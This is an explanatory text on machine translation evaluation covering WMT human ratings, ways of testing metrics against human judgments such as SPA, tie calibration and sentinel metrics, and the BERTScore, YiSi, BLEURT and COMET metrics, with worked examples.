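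Side-by-side ratings could be unfair to a system shown next to a better one. Being shown next to a stronger translation lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, while its position on the screen made almost no difference. The human translation ranked between third and fifth, depending on how many translations were on screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb took the top two places every time.

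For 2026, WMT planned contrastive evaluation of every system, without first excluding weak ones by their automatic scores. To keep this affordable, it would show annotators weaker systems less often as results came in, much as TrueSkill had once focused annotation on closely matched systems. The findings paper, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". WMT also chose the contrastive scores as the standard for testing that year's metrics.

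Rating weak systems less often makes sense if the aim is to find the best system. However, it makes the lower rankings less certain and partly gives up the advantage that Freitag and colleagues found in rating the same documents for every system. As weak systems appear less often, the remaining systems are also rated alongside stronger ones, which might lower their scores slightly.

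## How a metric is tested against human judgments

WMT has compared metrics with its human ratings since 2007. It has changed its measure of agreement several times, because a metric can look excellent under one measure and useless under another.

### Correlation and very bad systems

Until 2013, WMT ranked the translation systems by human score and by metric score, and calculated how well the two rankings correlated. This punished a metric for swapping two almost equal systems as heavily as for swapping two very different ones. In 2014 WMT switched to Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves:

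r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Here h is a system's human score, m is its metric score, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all systems. A system far from both averages adds a very large product to the top of the fraction. In this invented example, four systems are about equally good and one is dreadful:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 76 | 30 |
| Q | 74 | 31 |
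| R | 72 | 32 |
| S | 70 | 33 |
| T | 30 | 10 |

The metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order, so its correlation with the human scores for those systems is −1. Including T raises r to 0.97, because T alone contributes 592 of the 730 in the numerator. The metric is right only that T is bad, which is obvious from reading a few sentences of its output.

WMT's real data contained the same problem, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). To find outliers, they took the median human score and the median distance of the systems from it, multiplied that distance by 1.483, and removed any system more than 2.5 times this far from the median. (In the example, the median is 72 and the median distance is 2, so the limit is about 7.4 points. T is 42 points away.) In the 2019 evaluation of English-to-German translation, this removed 2 of 22 systems:

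| Metric | r, all 22 systems | r, without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

With all the systems included, BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1, and YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source instead of a reference, looked respectable. But YiSi-2 distinguished the remaining 20 systems no better than chance.

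Outliers can also make a metric look worse. For English into Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and its correlation with human judgments was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. A researcher who reports only the second figure hides a serious error that users should know about.

Mathur and colleagues also examined a concern from the 2019 evaluation that metrics stop working on the best systems. Correlations with human scores had often dropped when the organisers looked at only the top four systems, but correlations based on so few systems are unstable. For German into English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Replacing one system can't plausibly change a metric's quality that much, so the low correlations were weak evidence that metrics fail on the best systems.

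### Counting correct decisions

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. It limits the influence of outliers because only the order matters. In the example, T would count for no more if its score were even lower. The metric correctly orders the four pairs that include T but gets the other six wrong, so its accuracy is 40%, worse than guessing.

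WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. That year, Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft also used it, on 2.3 million ratings of sentences translated by 4,380 systems, whereas WMT's metrics task had about 170 systems a year. The Microsoft data covered 101 languages and 232 translation directions. The bilingual raters judged translations against the source, so an unusual reference translation could not influence them.

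COMET's overall lead over BLEU, 83% to 75%, averages easy and hard comparisons. The next table covers only pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly. The first two rows group these pairs by how often chance alone would produce such a difference between equally good systems.

| System pairs | Number | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% of the time | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
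| Between 0.1% and 5% of the time | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| Transcripts of parliamentary discussions | 78 | 93.6% | 61.5% |

BLEU did well when one system was obviously better, but it picked the wrong system about a quarter of the time when the difference was smaller. On the parliamentary transcripts, its accuracy was not far above guessing and chrF's was lower, at 57.7%, though 78 system pairs is a small sample. Over all 3,344 pairs, the accuracy of a version of COMET that uses no reference was within 0.2 percentage points of the standard version's.

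Kocmi and colleagues advised researchers to use COMET as their main metric, and a string-matching metric such as chrF as a secondary metric and for languages COMET does not support. They advised against using BLEU at all. They also recommended testing differences for statistical significance and publishing the systems' translations so that others could score them with new metrics. They could not fully follow the last recommendation themselves, because Microsoft released the ratings but not the texts.

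According to *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), errors in the human ratings make 100% accuracy impossible on average. The paper recommends that organisers publish an estimate of the highest attainable accuracy alongside the metrics' results.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy treats a hair's-breadth lead the same as a huge one. If human raters put two systems practically level, a metric still gets full marks or none depending on which of them it happens to place first. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed giving partial credit. Their soft pairwise accuracy, or SPA, is the average over all pairs of systems of

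1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Each p comes from a permutation test. Suppose raters score system X two points above system Y on average. In each of 1,000 rounds, a program decides at random, for every source segment, whether to swap the two systems' scores, then recalculates the difference between their averages. If X leads by two points or more in only 20 rounds, p(human) is 0.02, and X's original lead is unlikely to be due to chance. A p of 0.5 means the scores do not show which system is better, and a p near 1 means Y is clearly ahead. The program repeats the test with the metric's scores to get p(metric).

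The table compares the credit a metric would get for one pair of systems under each measure.

| p(human) | p(metric) | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |

In the second and third rows, the metric barely separates the systems, and a tiny change in its scores moves pairwise accuracy from 1 to 0 but SPA only from 0.62 to 0.42. In the last row, the metric ranks the same system higher as the raters do, but SPA is reduced because the metric's scores show a clear lead and the raters' scores do not.

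Pairwise accuracy also produces many ties between metrics. The 2022 English-to-German evaluation had 14 translation systems, which make 91 pairs, and the 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared had only 11 different accuracies. Five metrics shared the same one. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) gave every metric a different score. Under SPA, 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly, compared with 108 under pairwise accuracy. SPA's ranking of metrics also changed less when Thompson and colleagues left out some translation systems.

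Nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so Thompson and colleagues could not show directly that SPA is more accurate, only that it is steadier and separates more metrics. SPA also penalizes a metric for showing a clear difference between two systems when p(human) is near 0.5, even if the metric is right. A p(human) near 0.5 can mean that the systems are equally good, or that there were too few ratings to tell them apart.

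WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) since 2024. In the 2025 task, Lavie and colleagues calculated both SPA and pairwise accuracy, and the two scores were close, differing by at most 0.033 for any metric. But SPA separated the metrics into 20 significantly different groups, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.

### Ties between single translations

Ties are rare between the average scores of two systems but common between the scores of two translations of the same segment. In WMT's 2022 MQM ratings, 53% of the pairs of English-to-German translations had tied scores, usually because neither translation contained an error. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed that Kendall's τ, the usual measure at the segment level, handled these pairs badly. WMT had used several versions of τ, and none gave a metric credit for recognising that two translations were equally good.

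Deutsch and colleagues illustrated this with six translations, which here have error scores, so 0 is perfect:

| | Scores | Pairs right, of 15 | τ, as used in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 14 | 0.78 |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 1.00 |

Metric 1 scores the four perfect translations as perfect, and its only mistake is to reverse the order of the last two translations. Metric 2 gives different scores to perfect translations, yet its τ is 1 because the 2013 version of τ excluded every pair that people had tied.

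The version of τ in use by 2022 also had a loophole. This τ is undefined when a metric gives all translations of a segment the same score, and WMT left those segments out of the average. A metric could therefore improve its result by giving equal scores wherever the translations were hard to tell apart. MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up penalties, got a τ of 0.281 on its 773 remaining segments. MetricX, a Google metric trained on human scores, got 0.270 on 1,133 segments. On MaTESe's 773 segments, MetricX got 0.296, so MaTESe ranked higher only because the two averages covered different segments.

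Deutsch and colleagues replaced τ with a simple accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs in the right order + ties correctly predicted) / all pairs

This creates a new problem for metrics such as COMET, whose scores run to many decimal places and so rarely tie. COMET-22 gave tied scores to only 1.3% of the English-to-German pairs, while GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, did so for 70%. Tie calibration addresses this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a set threshold. A program tries many thresholds for each metric and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. For Metric 2, a threshold of 1 turns neighbouring scores into ties. This corrects three pairs of perfect translations but makes two correctly ordered pairs wrong, so the number of correct pairs rises from 9 to 10. Metric 1 does best with a threshold of 0 and stays at 14.

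GEMBA's rank depended heavily on the choice of measure. Among 18 metrics, it ranked first under the 2022 version of τ, fifteenth under the version WMT had used until 2020, and sixth under tie-calibrated accuracy. Scores under tie-calibrated accuracy also lie close together. The top metric, MetricX, got 60.5% of the pairs right, while a dummy metric that called every pair a tie got 53.4%.

The calibration uses the same human scores as the test. Deutsch and colleagues considered this fair because every metric gets the same treatment, but Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. They took GEMBA-MQM, a version of GEMBA that produces whole-number scores, and added tiny random numbers to its output. This broke ties without changing the order of any other scores, so the altered copy contained no new information about quality. Yet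 when human ties were rare, the copy did significantly better than the original. With no human ties, the copy would have ranked second and the original second to last. This is because calibration can remove ties from the copy by shrinking the threshold towards zero, but the original's equal scores stay tied at any threshold.

Calibrating on separate data doesn't fully solve this, because the best threshold depends on how common ties are. In Chinese-to-English data, the share of pairs tied in the human ratings rose from 23% in 2021 to 41% in 2022, and a threshold chosen on one year's data worked poorly on the other's. Perrella and colleagues still preferred separate data as the less flawed option. WMT continued to calibrate on the test data in 2025.

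### Sentinel metrics and comparisons within one source

Relative ranking compared only translations of the same sentence. Slider and MQM scores also allow comparisons between translations of different sentences. In 2021 and 2023, WMT pooled all the translations before calculating segment-level agreement. The organisers argued in 2021 that any other method would give only a partial picture.

Long, complicated sentences tend to get worse translations than short ones. When translations of different source sentences are pooled, a program that gives long sentences low scores will therefore agree with people to some extent without judging any translation. This doesn't work when comparing translations of the same source sentence. Translations A and B in the running example both come from the same German sentence, so a score that depended only on the German would be the same for both.

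To measure how much this mattered, Perrella and colleagues trained three "sentinel" metrics that lacked information needed to judge a translation properly. One received only the source, another only the reference, and the third only the translation. The source-only sentinel does not receive the translation, so any test in which it does well is rewarding something other than translation quality. The researchers entered all three in WMT's 2023 evaluation. The table shows Pearson correlations for single Chinese-to-English translations. XCOMET-Ensemble is a later relative of COMET.

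| Metric | All translations pooled | Same source only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, source only | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 |

When Perrella and colleagues pooled translations of different source texts, a program that never received the translations scored higher than COMET and GEMBA-MQM. When they compared only translations of the same source and averaged the results, that program's score dropped to zero and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh place to joint first. GEMBA-MQM probably rose because its language model wasn't trained on human translation scores, so it had less opportunity to learn shortcuts for predicting those scores without assessing the translation.

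The metrics that did best with pooling may rely partly on the same shortcuts. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). XCOMET-Ensemble and the sentinel are similar neural networks trained on largely the same data, which would explain some of the correlation. But XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, even though human annotators had rated many of these perfect or nearly perfect.

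Comparing translations only within one source has drawbacks too. A company deciding which segments to send to an editor has one translation of each, so it needs scores that are comparable across segments. A test within one source doesn't measure this. Perrella and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but didn't resolve it. Each of the averaged correlations is also based on few translations, because there is only one per system.

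In 2025, WMT evaluated metrics at the segment level with tie-calibrated accuracy, comparing only translations of the same source, and at the system level with SPA. It separately scored the error spans that metrics marked by how well their characters overlapped with human marks. As a check, Lavie and colleagues included two sentinels, one that saw only the source and one that saw only the translation. The source-only sentinel got 19% of segment-level pairs right, near the bottom of the table, because it gives every translation of a segment the same score and so can be right only when people had tied the pair. The translation-only sentinel got 49.4%, slightly more than GPT-4.1's 48.9%. Judging a translation without its source can legitimately reveal bad grammar but not a missing "not", so this result is a reason to trust both GPT-4.1's segment scores and the test less.

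Researchers are still proposing new measures. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) suggests correlating the differences between translations' scores. It tests this measure on the sentinels, arguing that a good measure should rank them low. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) rates metrics by how much human work they save when an evaluation combines their scores with a smaller number of human ratings. On the 2022 English-to-German data, one version of MetricX ranked first by correlation within one source, but fifth by annotation saved and by three other measures.

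### What a score difference means

All these measures rate a metric as a whole, but someone who sees a new system score one point higher than an old one needs to know whether people would notice the improvement. Lavie and colleagues estimated this from the 14 language pairs with references in the 2025 task. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the human scores differed significantly. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant human difference for each difference in the metric's score, and found the score difference at which that probability reached 80%. They did the same for differences that were significant according to the metric's own scores.

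| Metric | 80% chance of significance in the metric's scores | 80% chance of significance in human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |

BLEU and chrF run from 0 to 100 here, while COMET-22 scores are normally between 0 and 1. For each metric, people needed a difference roughly three to four times as large. A significant lead in BLEU means that the system would probably also lead in BLEU on other sentences of the same kind, but it doesn't guarantee better translations. Even the 0.87 points needed for a significant lead is more than the half point that researchers have often treated as meaningful.

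With a larger test set, smaller differences between systems become statistically significant. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi and three co-authors scored the same systems on larger and larger samples of sentences. The average difference between the systems hardly changed, but the probability of getting it by chance kept falling. With enough sentences, even a difference too small for any reader to notice will be significant.

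They therefore used 6,530 pairs of systems from Microsoft's evaluations to work out how often a score difference of a given size agrees with the human ranking. The higher-scoring system was also the one people ranked higher about 80% of the time when it led by 2.34 points on BLEU, 1.63 on chrF or 0.0056 on COMET-22. These thresholds are lower than those from 2025 because people only had to rank the two systems in the same order, not find a significant difference. Agreement of 90% required a lead of 3.05 points on chrF or 0.0094 on COMET-22, and no BLEU lead was large enough to reach it.

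BLEU is much more reliable for comparing versions of the same system than for comparing systems built by different teams. When one system was an improved version of the other, a lead of 2 BLEU points matched the human ranking about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the two systems, it matched about 55% of the time, little better than chance. This strongly supports Callison-Burch and colleagues' 2006 advice to use BLEU only to compare similar systems. CometKiwi, a neural metric that needs no reference translation, was about equally reliable in both situations.

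Mathur and colleagues concluded that a threshold strict enough to keep out false improvements would require unrealistically large score gains, even with the best metrics of 2019, while a lenient one would let through changes that people do not consider improvements. NiuTrans's 1.1-point BLEU lead over Tohoku, which Marie and colleagues used as a warning, falls between the two BLEU thresholds for 2025. It is large enough to count as significant in BLEU but far too small to predict the preference of human judges, who ranked Tohoku first.

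## Matching meanings with embeddings: BERTScore and YiSi

METEOR can match "panel" with "committee" only if its synonym list contains that pair. Embedding metrics instead compare words using numbers that a neural network has learned from ordinary text, so two words can match to different degrees.

### Words as lists of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program such as word2vec learns these vectors from large amounts of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. For example, "committee" and "panel" both appear near words like "meet", "vote" and "report", so they get similar vectors.

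Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (|x| × |y|)

Here |x| is the length of the vector x, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If "committee" were (3, 4) and "panel" were (4, 3), the top of the fraction would be 24 and both lengths would be 5, giving a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

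Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so "panel" has one vector whether it means a group of experts or a sheet of wood. BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, calculates a new vector for each word from the whole sentence around it. These vectors, called contextual embeddings, also reflect word order. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so matching them with fixed vectors would give a perfect score. With contextual embeddings, "Florida" has a somewhat different vector in each phrase.

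### How BERTScore works

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, built a metric from these vectors:

1. BERT or a similar model calculates a vector for every token in the translation and the reference. A token is a word or, for rarer words, a piece of one.
2. For each token in the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the translation. The average of these similarities is the recall, R.
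3. For each token in the translation, it finds the most similar token in the reference. The average is the precision, P.
4. The final score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The matching is "greedy": every token takes its best match, even if another token has already taken the same one.

The following table applies this to the running example with invented similarities. The similarity is 0.8 between "committee" and "panel" and between "plan" and "proposal", 0.7 between "approve" and "rejected", and 0.5 between "did" and "rejected". "Not" has a similarity of 0.6 with its nearest counterpart in A and B. Identical words count as 1, although in practice their contextual vectors would differ slightly.

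| Translation | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "not" is missing | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| B: "On Monday the panel rejected the proposal" | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0 |
| C: "proposal" for "plan" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

B gains most because it gets partial credit for "panel", "rejected" and "proposal", and the matching doesn't penalize it for starting with "On Monday". But A still scores as high as C, because "not" is only one token in ten and even that gets partial credit.

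BERTScore can also give rare words more weight, using each word's inverse document frequency (idf), which is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. This helped in some of Zhang and colleagues' translation tests but not in others, so they left it out of their later experiments. Like NIST's weights, idf weighting would probably help Translation A.

### YiSi-1 and MoverScore

YiSi, named after the Cantonese word for "meaning", is slightly older than BERTScore. Its 2018 version used word2vec, and its simple way of comparing words helped to inspire BERTScore. Lo (2019), in *YiSi*, then replaced word2vec with BERT. The main version, YiSi-1, always uses idf weights and can match short sequences of words as well as single ones. It also gives recall more weight:

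YiSi-1 = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R), with α = 0.7

With the invented similarities above and no idf weighting, A would score 0.972 and C 0.980, because the missing "not" lowers only A's recall. Idf weighting would then lower C's score relative to A's, since "plan" is rarer than "not".

YiSi-1 can also use a program that identifies who did what to whom, and compare those roles. In Lo's tests, this improved results for some languages and slightly worsened them for others.

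*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) replaces greedy matching with earth mover's distance. It treats each word of the translation as a pile of earth, with bigger piles for rarer words. It then finds the way to move all the earth onto the words of the reference that minimizes the total of each amount moved times the distance between the two words' vectors. A pile can be split among several reference words, but each reference word must receive exactly its share, so ten words can't all match the same one without penalty.

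This refinement made little difference. On WMT's 2017 translations into English, MoverScore's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.743, compared with 0.719 for BERTScore. But MoverScore also combined several layers of BERT and used a version further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When Zhang and colleagues gave BERTScore the same improvements, the average was 0.739 with greedy matching and 0.737 with earth mover's distance. They were testing a rival to their own metric, but Zhao and colleagues, who developed MoverScore, had also found the two kinds of matching about equally good.

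### The first comparisons with BLEU

Zhang et al. and Lo both tested their metrics on WMT's 2018 data, in which people had rated translations on a slider. The table shows their published Kendall's τ values for single translations, averaged over seven languages translated into English.

| Metric | Average τ |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.234 |
| chrF | 0.287 |
| YiSi-1 with word2vec | 0.305 |
| RUSE, trained on human ratings | 0.325 |
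| YiSi-1 with BERT | 0.363 |
| BERTScore | 0.365 |

BERTScore ranked about 68% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 62% for BLEU. Fixed embeddings were only slightly better than matching characters, and most of the gain came from using BERT. Zhao and colleagues found the same on the 2017 data, where their method's average correlation rose from 0.471 with word2vec to 0.725 with BERT.

For translation out of English, BERTScore's average lead over chrF shrank from 0.078 to 0.029, probably because chrF already handles word endings well and because BERTScore had to use a multilingual model for most of these languages instead of a larger English one.

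The gain was also small for whole systems. For six of the seven languages translated into English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was at least 0.97, and BERTScore's was about 0.99. For Turkish, which had only five systems, BLEU's correlation was 0.66 and BERTScore's was 0.50. Mathur and colleagues later showed that a few very bad systems can make correlations much higher. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly assembled 100 artificial systems by mixing real systems' translations, then checked how often each metric gave its top score to the system that humans rated best. For German into English, BLEU did so 80% of the time and BERTScore 82%.

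### Opposites, names and numbers

Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, even if they are opposites like "approve" and "reject", which people use in much the same sentences about plans. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives an example of a translation that reversed the reference's sentiment but still got a BERTScore of 0.85.

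Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, measured the effect of negation on a larger scale. They kept each machine translation unchanged and had a language model add or remove a negation in the reference. BERTScore fell by an average of 0.011 and wrongly rose in only about 5% of cases. When they instead replaced the reference with a neighbouring passage from the same document, it fell by an average of 0.066. Reversing a negation therefore usually lowers the score, but so little that a few harmless synonyms could easily have a larger effect.

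Older metrics had the same problem. In Kim and colleagues' test, chrF fell by 5 points for a reversed negation and by 27 for the neighbouring passage, about the same proportion. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that BERTScore was more sensitive to negations and antonyms than any other metric in the original test on DEMETR, Karpinska and colleagues' set of deliberately damaged translations. The paper's own metric, trained on negated sentences, was more sensitive still.

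Names, dates and numbers cause similar trouble. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from best (1) to worst (560) by human score, BERTScore and BLEU, and looked for large disagreements:

| Reference | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "knowledge of the German language" | "knowledge of English" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "On Monday night" | "in the night of Tuesday" | 413 | 135 | 55 |
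| "about 5ft 11in tall" | "about 1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 | 528 |

"Monday" and "Tuesday" occur in nearly identical sentences, so their vectors are close even though confusing them would make a reader miss a meeting. The two heights in the last row are about the same, but neither metric can convert feet into metres.

Kim and colleagues also report that replacing names in the reference raised BERTScore in 95% of cases. This result is hard to interpret because chrF also rose, by 43 points out of 100, in the same test. Wrong names in a reference should reduce its overlap with the translation, so something else about those references had probably changed.

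Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, looked for other small errors that the metric misses. Each German sentence in their test had two good English translations and one or two bad ones. They used one good translation as the reference and checked whether BERTScore rated the other above the bad ones. It did so 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. BERTScore always succeeded when the difficulty was an ambiguous word, but only 43% of the time when the difficulty was a function word. For example, with "You're crazy, aren't you?" as the reference, "You're crazy, right?" is a good translation and "You're crazy, or?" is a bad one.

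BERTScore did much worse when the reference resembled the faulty translation. In a second set of texts, Hanna and Bojar had a faulty machine translation, a corrected version of it and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore ranked the corrected version above the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. With the corrected version as the reference, it ranked the faulty translation above the independent one at least half the time for every type of error except untranslated words. BLEU did so at least 87% of the time. Evaluations that save money by using corrected machine output as references, as WMT encouraged for 2026, may have the same problem.

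Hanna and Bojar concluded that BERTScore may work better for comparing very different systems than closely related ones, whereas BLEU is usually recommended for comparing closely related systems.

### Reading a BERTScore

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores cluster near the top of that range. To estimate the score for unrelated sentences, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences for each language and model. Their published figures imply that such pairs average about 0.83 with the model they recommended for English, and about 0.61 with a multilingual model for German. A score of 0.85 could therefore be poor or fairly good, depending on the model.

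BERTScore can be rescaled as (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. For example, an English score of 0.943 becomes 0.66. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how the translations rank.

Even rescaled scores are a weak guide to quality on their own. In Hanna and Bojar's tests, pairs of correct translations of the same German sentence averaged 0.587 when compared with each other. In a different data set, learners' English sentences that still contained five errors averaged 0.812 against corrected versions. The learners' sentences scored higher because they shared most of their wording with the corrections.

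The choice of layer matters too. A network like BERT processes a sentence in a series of layers, and each layer produces its own vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models and found that the middle layers usually worked better than the last ones. The best layer was the 9th of 12 for the basic BERT model, the 17th of 24 for the large English model they recommended, and the 7th of 24 for XLNet, another large model. BERTScores are comparable only if they use the same model, layer, rescaling and weights. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues ran BERTScore with XLM-RoBERTa, a newer multilingual model, so their scores can't be compared directly with those from 2019.

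### References, speed and human ratings

BERTScore and YiSi-1 still need a human reference. Lo's YiSi-2 doesn't, because it uses embeddings that cover both languages. On the 2018 data, its average τ for translation into English was 0.125, about half of BLEU's, and its τ from English into Czech was slightly negative. Lo attributed these results to the lack of a reference in the target language, which left the metric with little basis for measuring fluency.

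Reference-based metrics also depend on the reference being right. Kim and colleagues examined the human references that experts had annotated for WMT from 2022 to 2024. Between 19% and 87% of segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. In all three language pairs from 2024, the best machine system scored better than the human reference.

Both texts have to pass through a neural network, but this takes little time. On a graphics card, Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 sentences with BERTScore in 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for sacreBLEU.

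The main advantage of embedding metrics over trained metrics is that they don't have to be trained on human ratings. RUSE, the trained metric in the 2018 comparison, was available only for translation into English, and extending it to other languages would have required more ratings and more training. BERTScore could be used immediately for the 104 languages that multilingual BERT covered. Zhang and colleagues did use human ratings to choose the best layer of each model, but that is one setting per model rather than millions of trained parameters.

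YiSi-1 ranked first for single segments at WMT in 2025, when many of the languages were new, perhaps partly because it doesn't depend on past ratings. *Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (2026), a study of machine translation for Coptic, chose BERTScore as its main metric because of the 2025 results. These metrics still need good embeddings. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore was less stable with multilingual BERT for languages with little training text.

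## Learned metrics: regression on human scores

BERTScore and YiSi-1 measure how similar a translation is to a reference. A learned metric instead predicts the score a human rater would give. Developers train a neural network on translations that people have already rated, adjusting it until its predictions come close to those ratings. If raters regularly penalize a missing "not" heavily, the network can learn to do the same without an explicit rule.

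The usual measure of closeness is squared error. Suppose raters gave Translation A, "The committee did approve the plan on Monday", 30 points out of 100. A prediction of 80 has a squared error of 50², or 2,500, and a prediction of 40 has a squared error of 10², or 100. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce the average squared error over all the rated translations. Predicting a number in this way is called regression.

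BEER (2014) and RUSE (2018) were early learned metrics. BEER relied mainly on hand-designed features, and RUSE on pretrained sentence embeddings. Learned metrics did not always outperform untrained ones. On WMT's 2017 translations into English, BEER's average Kendall's τ was 0.391, while the untrained chrF++ reached 0.396.

### BLEURT: practice on damaged sentences

Those figures come from *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), which introduced a learned metric for English built at Google. BLEURT passes the reference and the translation through BERT together, which yields a single vector for the pair. A final layer multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Training adjusts both this layer and BERT.

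Ratings were scarce, with only 5,360 available for training before the 2017 test. Sellam and colleagues therefore added a practice stage that needed no human raters. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and altered them in three ways:

- BERT filled in words that a program had blanked out.
- A translation system translated the passage into another language and back.
- A program deleted random words from some of the results.

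This produced about 6.5 million pairs, each containing an original and an altered version. For each pair, the network learned to predict nine signals that programs could calculate, including the pair's BLEU score and BERTScore, the probability that one version was a back-translation of the other, and whether the original implied or contradicted the altered version. The network then learned from human ratings.

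The table shows the average τ for translations into English. Sellam and colleagues calculated all the values themselves, so the figures differ somewhat from others published for the same years.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings available for training | 5,360 | 9,492 | 147,691 |
| BLEU | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT without the practice stage | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
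| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

Pre-training on synthetic sentence pairs helped most when human ratings were scarcest. However, BLEURT's lead over BERTScore was modest and did not grow with the number of ratings, although the 2018 and 2019 test ratings were also noisier.

The practice stage mattered more in a test of quality drift. Translation systems improve, so a metric trained on old output has to score better translations than those it was trained on. Sellam and colleagues simulated this by training on poorly rated translations and testing on highly rated ones. As they made the split more extreme, BLEURT without practice soon fell below BERTScore and then below BLEU. With practice, it fell below them only in the most extreme case, when just 12% of the training ratings remained.

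Practice at predicting BERTScore and the back-translation probabilities improved the final metric, while practice at predicting BLEU made it slightly worse.

### How COMET turns three texts into a score

BLEURT works only for English and never uses the source. COMET, which the translation company Unbabel released in the same year, covers many languages and uses all three texts. Its standard form works as follows:

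1. XLM-RoBERTa, a network trained on text in about 100 languages, processes the source, the translation and the reference separately. Each layer of the network produces a vector for every token.
2. COMET combines the layers using weights that it learns in training, whereas BERTScore uses a single layer. It then averages the token vectors, which leaves one vector for each text: s for the source, h for the translation and r for the reference.
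3. It compares h with s and with r, number by number. Multiplying the matching numbers gives h ⊙ s and h ⊙ r, and subtracting them and ignoring the sign gives |h − s| and |h − r|.
4. It joins these four vectors to h and r in one long list, and a small neural network turns the list into a score.

To see why the comparisons help, suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the second happened to reflect negation. Translation A's vector might be (0.8, 0.1), the reference's (0.8, 0.9) and the source's (0.7, 0.8).

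| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| h ⊙ s | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| h ⊙ r | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| \|h − s\| | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| \|h − r\| | 0 | 0.8 |

Cosine similarity would combine both positions into one value, about 0.75 for A and the reference. The small network receives them separately, so it can learn to lower the score far more for a gap in the second position than for a gap in the first. In practice, a single position is unlikely to represent negation. The vectors in the original COMET have 768 numbers each, so the small network receives a list of 4,608 numbers.

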